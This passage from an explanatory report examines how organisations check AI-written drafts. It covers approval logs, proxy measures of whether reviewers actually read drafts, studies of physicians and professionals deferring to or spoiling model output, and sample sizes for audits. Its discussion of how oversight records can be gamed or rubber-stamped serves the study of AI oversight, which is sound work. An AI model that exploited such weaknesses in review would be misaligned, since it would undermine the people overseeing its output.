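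Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and letting only people approve. The evidence comes from one small company. The person running the system wrote it up, and no auditor has assessed it. But the same thing could happen in a hospital if an agent worked through a doctor's login.

Separate accounts would prove that a person clicked, but not that they read anything. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), the share of code changes with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without a comment stayed at around 50%. Some of these approvals may have followed careful reading, but the log doesn't show which ones.

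Jarmak proposes testing the approval process itself by checking whether reviewers receive the evidence they need, whether a rejection blocks the action and whether a modified action needs new approval. Jarmak's own approval queue failed the test, although it was meant to reserve certain decisions for humans.

### Logged measures that show more

Other data can say more about a review than the approval does, but each measure has a weakness:

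| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time the draft was open | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the text | The reviewer may have been doing something else |
| Sources opened | Which statements the reviewer could have checked | Opening a page isn't reading it, and a doctor who knows the patient may not need to |
| Edits, with reasons | Corrections of fact, as distinct from style | A reviewer can edit a draft and still leave its error in |
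| Rejections, compared with the known error rate | Reviewers who accept everything | Someone has to measure the error rate separately |
| Planted errors found | The share of errors a reviewer catches | Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones |

The first two are better evidence that a check didn't happen than that it did. A doctor who approves a 600-word summary after ten seconds can't have read it, but one who had it open for five minutes may or may not have read it.

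*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends the last two measures, as well as comparing review times with the time available and checking decision records for missing fields. It argues that a person who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't really reviewing. That holds only over a large enough number of drafts. If 1% of drafts are wrong, even a perfect reviewer has a 61% chance of finding nothing to correct in a batch of 50.

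*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high correction rate isn't necessarily good either, so it recommends looking closely at individual cases as well as the numbers. In the table's example of a wrong statement about a blood thinner, a supervisor would need to read the source to see that the edit was an improvement.

People may also change their behaviour to suit a measure. The American Accounting Association's *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions* summarises an experiment in which 182 experienced auditors planned more hours for accounts they expected regulators to inspect. They took those hours from other accounts, even though the risk of error hadn't changed. If a hospital judged its doctors by how many links they opened, some would probably click links without reading them. Planted errors are harder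 to game because they measure what the reviewer catches.

### Trust in logged work

There is very little direct evidence on whether an audit trail changes how much professionals trust AI work. Experiments in auditing and medicine have mostly varied the advice, its source or the explanation, rather than the record of the work.

Auditors appear to start out sceptical of AI. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, summarise earlier experiments in which auditors relied less on contradictory evidence from an AI system than on the same evidence from a human specialist. Because these experiments compared AI evidence with human evidence, they can't show whether a log would have made a difference. Wisconsin School of Business' *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026) describes research on how the responses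 of auditors' clients, financial executives, to financial reports and auditor oversight differ when AI is used.

The layout of a record may influence decisions. *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects That Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy*, a study of ordinary audit paperwork, reports that auditors are more likely to keep last year's risk ratings when the form already contains them than when they start with a blank form and have last year's file beside it. An audit trail that fills in "source supports statement" for the reviewer to confirm might have the same effect.

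The closest evidence from software is about explanations rather than audit trails. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 people decided whether to accept code changes after seeing an AI's recommendation with varying amounts of explanation. They reported the most trust when given the fullest explanations, but they also rejected the AI's advice more often.

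In *Human-in-the-Loop AI-Assisted Full Text Review for Safety Evidence Identification*, Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues tested a drug-safety tool that screened about 500 papers on five drugs. The tool showed its reasoning, highlighted passages and linked to the source. One experienced reviewer agreed with about 98% of its decisions. But the reviewer saw the tool's answers before deciding, and the study used the reviewer's decisions as the correct ones. The high agreement could mean that the tool was accurate, that the reviewer deferred to it, or both. The researchers work for the company that makes the tool, and they didn't measure trust.

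In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 participants tested AI systems for faults with help from an AI agent. They often accepted the agent's assessments and draft reports with few changes. If this also happens in financial audits, the audit file could contain a well-written account of judgments that no auditor had seriously examined.

Bloomberg Law's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026) describes a survey in which finance executives expected auditors with AI tools to explain better how they reach their findings. Half of the respondents thought AI had improved their latest audit, though both answers reflect expectations and impressions rather than behaviour.

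## Whether human review still improves the work of stronger models

An audit trail can show that a reviewer changed a draft, but not whether the change improved it. Stronger models leave reviewers less to correct, and in some recent experiments, people working with AI did worse than the best models alone.

### An experiment with 13 models

Much of the case that people lower the quality of good model output rests on an experiment in Merali's (2025) *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. Merali preregistered the study and recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through Prolific. Participants needed at least a year's experience and a salary above $40,000, and the screening survey rejected about 90% of applicants. They worked either without AI or with one of 13 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, which Merali assigned at random.

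The tasks, such as analysing test results or evaluating vendor contracts, took about 26 minutes each. People with more than five years' experience in the same field graded the work from 0 to 7. Participants earned $15 for a submission that scored at least 2, and another $15 if it scored 5 or more.

Task time fell by about 8% for each year of model progress. That estimate includes people without AI, treated as if they had a model from November 2022, so part of the drop may come from having any model at all rather than a newer one. Across all 13 models, people with AI finished only about two and a half minutes sooner than people without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

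Merali compared quality on the tasks that involved only analysis and writing. People averaged 3.52 without AI and 4.34 with it. Weaker models scored about 3.3 to 3.7 alone, so people working with them did better than either did alone. The strongest models scored between 5 and 6 alone, but people working with them averaged only about 4.3.

Merali measured a model's strength by the amount of computation used to train it. With ten times the computation, a model working alone scored 0.51 points higher, but the scores of people using a model did not rise (−0.03 points). Merali concludes that people can improve a model's output only when it is slightly better than their own, and that they lower the quality of output that is better than that towards their own level.

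### Did people spoil good drafts?

Participants were given a chatbot to use as much or as little as they liked, rather than a finished draft to review. Some may have described only part of the task to it or written most of the answer themselves. The results therefore don't show that participants made excellent drafts worse.

One task was much closer to professional review. Managers had to correct a junior analyst's report, which looked AI-written, by checking its figures against two International Monetary Fund documents. But Merali classed this as a task that needs outside tools, so it isn't part of the comparison with models working alone.

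The bonus may also have limited the quality of submissions. A grade of 7 paid no more than a 5, so participants had no financial reason to perfect a good answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because an average grade of 4.3 means many submissions didn't earn the bonus.

The comparison is also small, with 167 submissions from people using AI (about 13 per model) and 109 grades for models alone. The results are compatible with a change in assisted quality of anywhere from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of about 0.3 for each tenfold increase in compute. Assisted quality therefore probably rose more slowly than that of the models' own work, but it may not have been flat.

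In an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators (Merali, 2024), each tenfold increase in the model's training compute raised the translators' grades by 0.18 standard deviations, a small improvement. Translators can compare every sentence with the original, which may make it easier for them to recognise when the model's version is better than their own.

Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) studied editing more directly in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They analysed keystrokes from 869 sessions in which people revised human-written and AI-written abstracts of computer science papers. Software scored the text on qualities such as sentence structure and coherence. Edits tended to improve the weakest passages and make the strongest ones worse.

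When language models did the editing, they also improved the weakest abstracts and made the best ones worse. The decline may therefore have less to do with human editors than with editing text that already scores very highly, since almost any change is likely to lower the score. The scores measure style, so correcting a false number would not raise them.

### Physicians, models and both together

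In medicine, older models also did better alone than when physicians used them. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher than physicians with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) describes this result and reports a new trial with GPT-5.

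In the new trial, 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult written cases, naming up to three possible diseases for each. Participants without AI named the correct disease in 37.2% of cases, and those who saw GPT-5's suggestions named it in 57.5%. GPT-5 alone named it in 77.1%.

When GPT-5 was right and their own answer was wrong, participants corrected it in only 85 of 178 cases. This hurt their accuracy more than incorrect suggestions did. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a participant saw an incorrect suggestion.

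In the dermatology study *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions, then saw an AI assistant's answers with cited sources and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

The published counts imply that the assistant alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Starting from that number, one can work out why the physicians ended up with only 608:

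- In 31 decisions, the assistant was wrong and the physician kept a correct answer.
- In 61, the assistant was right and the physician kept a wrong answer.
- In 6, both were right at first and the physician switched to a wrong answer.

In 692 decisions (94%), at least one of the physician and the assistant had the right answer. A physician who always knew which one to believe would have been much more accurate than the assistant. Citations were an unreliable guide to which answer was right. When the assistant was wrong, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported the assistant, but in only 2 of the 25 where they saw no supporting source.

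Changing how physicians and a model work together may narrow the gap between their joint performance and the model's own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 that compared its view of a case with theirs and commented on the differences (*From Tool to Teammate*). Physicians scored 85% when the model gave its view first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The model alone scored 87%, which was not significantly higher than either team's score, though this figure comes from only 30 of its answers.

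Kahn describes a study in which physicians using ChatGPT outperformed ChatGPT alone, but only if ChatGPT gave its diagnosis first. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the order made no significant difference to the total score. Physicians did, however, choose better final diagnoses and next steps when the model answered first.

Two other studies also found no significant difference between the team and the model alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 simulated consultations, and an AI assistant raised their accuracy from 62.3% to 74.6%. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* compared treatment decisions in only five cases. Studies this small could easily miss a real difference in either direction.

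### Teams that beat the model

Physicians clearly improved a strong model's drafts in a Japanese study of a task much closer to draft-and-review. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (Kokita, Haruna and colleagues, 2026) used 15 questions that intensive-care patients or their families might ask near the end of life. Some physicians answered from scratch, while others revised answers by GPT-5. Healthcare workers and members of the public rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

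The revised drafts scored highest for both medical soundness and empathy. The biggest gain was in empathy, which healthcare workers rated at 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for both GPT-5 alone and physicians alone. Only seven physicians produced the answers, and the raters often disagreed, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. In Kyoto, specialists also rated edited drafts above both unedited drafts and documents physicians wrote themselves.

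| Task and measure | People alone | People with a model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis and writing, grade out of 7 (Merali) | 3.5 | 4.3 | 5–6 for the strongest |
| Kidney cases (Bentegeac and colleagues) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Skin questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Diagnostic reasoning (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 82–85% | 87%, not significantly higher |
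| End-of-life explanations, medical soundness out of 5 (Kokita and colleagues) | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

People can also add to a model's work without reviewing it. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), software combined diagnoses that physicians and five models had made separately for more than 2,000 cases. The combined diagnoses were more accurate than those from physicians alone or models alone, because physicians and models made different mistakes. When a model missed the right diagnosis, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time.

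Those physicians hadn't seen the models' answers, so the answers couldn't mislead them. However, the models dated from 2024 or earlier, and physicians would probably catch fewer of a current model's mistakes.

Legal studies rarely compare people working alone, AI working alone and people working with AI. Kahn reports a test by the company Vals AI in which AI tools scored 74% to 78% on legal research and lawyers scored 69%, but no lawyers used the tools. Legal Cheek's *ai beats lawyers at legal research study finds* (2025) reports that lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question. Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* describes a randomised trial that gave law students one of two AI tools or none, but did not test the AI alone. The Los Angeles trial allows the full comparison, and students using the assistant scored about one point higher than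 the assistant alone.

### What average grades leave out

Merali reports an overall grade for each submission, not the number of errors in it. The experiment therefore can't show whether people corrected mistakes that the graders missed. An accountable expert who knows the client or patient might correct such mistakes.

Experts can also disagree about what counts as better work. *Judge AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model decided cases that human judges had decided under nearly identical conditions. The model followed the law more accurately than the judges, but its strict approach resembled that of students not qualified to be judges. Whether this makes it a better judge depends on how much freedom one thinks judges should have to depart from the rules.

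An average can also obscure a rare but disastrous error. Suppose 99 of 100 drafts deserve a grade of 6 and one, which recommends a fatal dose, deserves a 0, for an average of 5.94. If reviewers removed the fatal dose but their clumsy edits left every draft at 4.3, average quality would fall by more than a quarter, but a hospital would still prefer the reviewed drafts.

Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that medical AI is reliable on common cases but fails on rare ones. They cite a test in which five leading models interpreted a brain scan, and one model mistook a stroke caused by a blocked artery for a bleed. A doctor who believed it might withhold urgent clot-dissolving treatment. The test used only one scan, so it doesn't measure how often such mistakes happen.

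Written test cases may also overstate how well the models perform. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which models outperformed people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was more realistic or the clinicians were more experienced.

None of this justifies continued human review if reviewers miss the rare failures, and the physicians who edited replies to patients usually missed them.

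### How many clean audits are enough?

An organisation that wants to stop reviewing every draft needs to know how often the model is wrong. In Lijo's main example, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Auditors can examine a random sample of drafts to show that a model's error rate is below this threshold.

If the true error rate is q, the chance of finding no errors in k drafts is (1 − q)^k. Once this chance falls below 5%, a clean run is good evidence that the error rate is lower than q. The number of audits needed is approximately

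clean audits ≈ 3 ÷ tolerable error rate

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, because 5% is one in 20. By Lijo's exact calculation, a threshold of 0.85% requires 352 drafts, all free of errors. A threshold of 5% would require only 59, and one of 0.1% almost 3,000.

Even a good model, with a true error rate of 0.2%, would have only about an even chance of passing this test of 352 audits without an error. After one error, the auditors would need about 560 audits in total, with no further errors, to reach the same level of confidence. They can't restart the count after each error, because a bad model would eventually pass by luck.

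The calculation assumes that auditors find every error. If they found only a third, as the physicians editing replies did, they would need more than 1,000 clean audits. If they never compared the drafts with the full record, even thousands of clean audits would be weak evidence that nothing was omitted.

A hospital has to meet the requirement separately for each kind of task. Suppose it audits 352 discharge summaries, 300 for short stays and 52 for long, complicated ones, and finds no errors. The 52 clean audits show only that the error rate for long stays is probably below 5.6%, a limit more than six times the tolerable rate.

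The audit count starts again from zero after a model update, because the earlier audits tested a different system. The new version may make fewer errors overall but more in one type of document. A new prompt or a change in how the hospital stores its notes could have the same effect. If the hospital writes 100 long-stay summaries a month, auditing 352 would take about three and a half months, and the supplier may well have released another version by then.

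The hospital can save some of this work by keeping the audited cases and a list of the facts each summary must contain. Auditors could then run the new version on the same cases and check its summaries against the lists. That would be faster than starting with unfamiliar records, but auditors would still have to look for new errors.

### Full review, sampling and no review

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 drafts, and Lijo's figures apply. A 10-minute check finds 86% of errors, repairing each one takes 10 minutes, and each missed error takes up 600 minutes later. The hospital can check every draft, a random 10% of them, or none. The table shows the total time lost to checking, repairs and missed errors for each option.

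| Share of drafts with an error | Check all | Check a random 10% | Check none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 316 hours | 932 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 1% | 182 hours | 108 hours | 100 hours |
| 0.2% | 170 hours | 35 hours | 20 hours |

Checking every draft is better than checking none if more than about 2% of drafts are wrong. This threshold is higher than Lijo's 0.85% because every check here lasts ten minutes, whereas a sensible reviewer would spend less time on a better model's drafts. The time lost to each uncaught error matters even more. If each one wasted 100 hours instead of ten, full review would be worthwhile above an error rate of about 0.2%. These figures assume that reviewers never spoil a good draft. If they did, full review would be less worthwhile.

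Sampling never loses the fewest hours of the options in the table, because reviewers who check a tenth of the drafts find only about a tenth of the errors that full review would find. Sampling mainly helps the hospital notice when the error rate changes. Suppose a model update raises the rate from 0.2% to 10%. Reviewers checking 100 of the next 1,000 drafts would find eight or nine errors on average, and the hospital could return to full review. Without the sample, it would lose an extra 980 hours for every 1,000 drafts until someone noticed the problem another way.

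A smaller deterioration is harder to detect. If the rate rose to 2%, reviewers would have about a one-in-six chance of finding no errors in the same sample. A hospital could reduce this risk by temporarily checking more drafts after each update.

Sampling doesn't protect a patient whose faulty summary isn't in the sample. A hospital might reasonably accept that risk for appointment reminders but not for medication changes. Where the rules require a practitioner to authenticate every discharge summary, sampling could supplement the doctor's review, but the doctor would still have to sign each summary.
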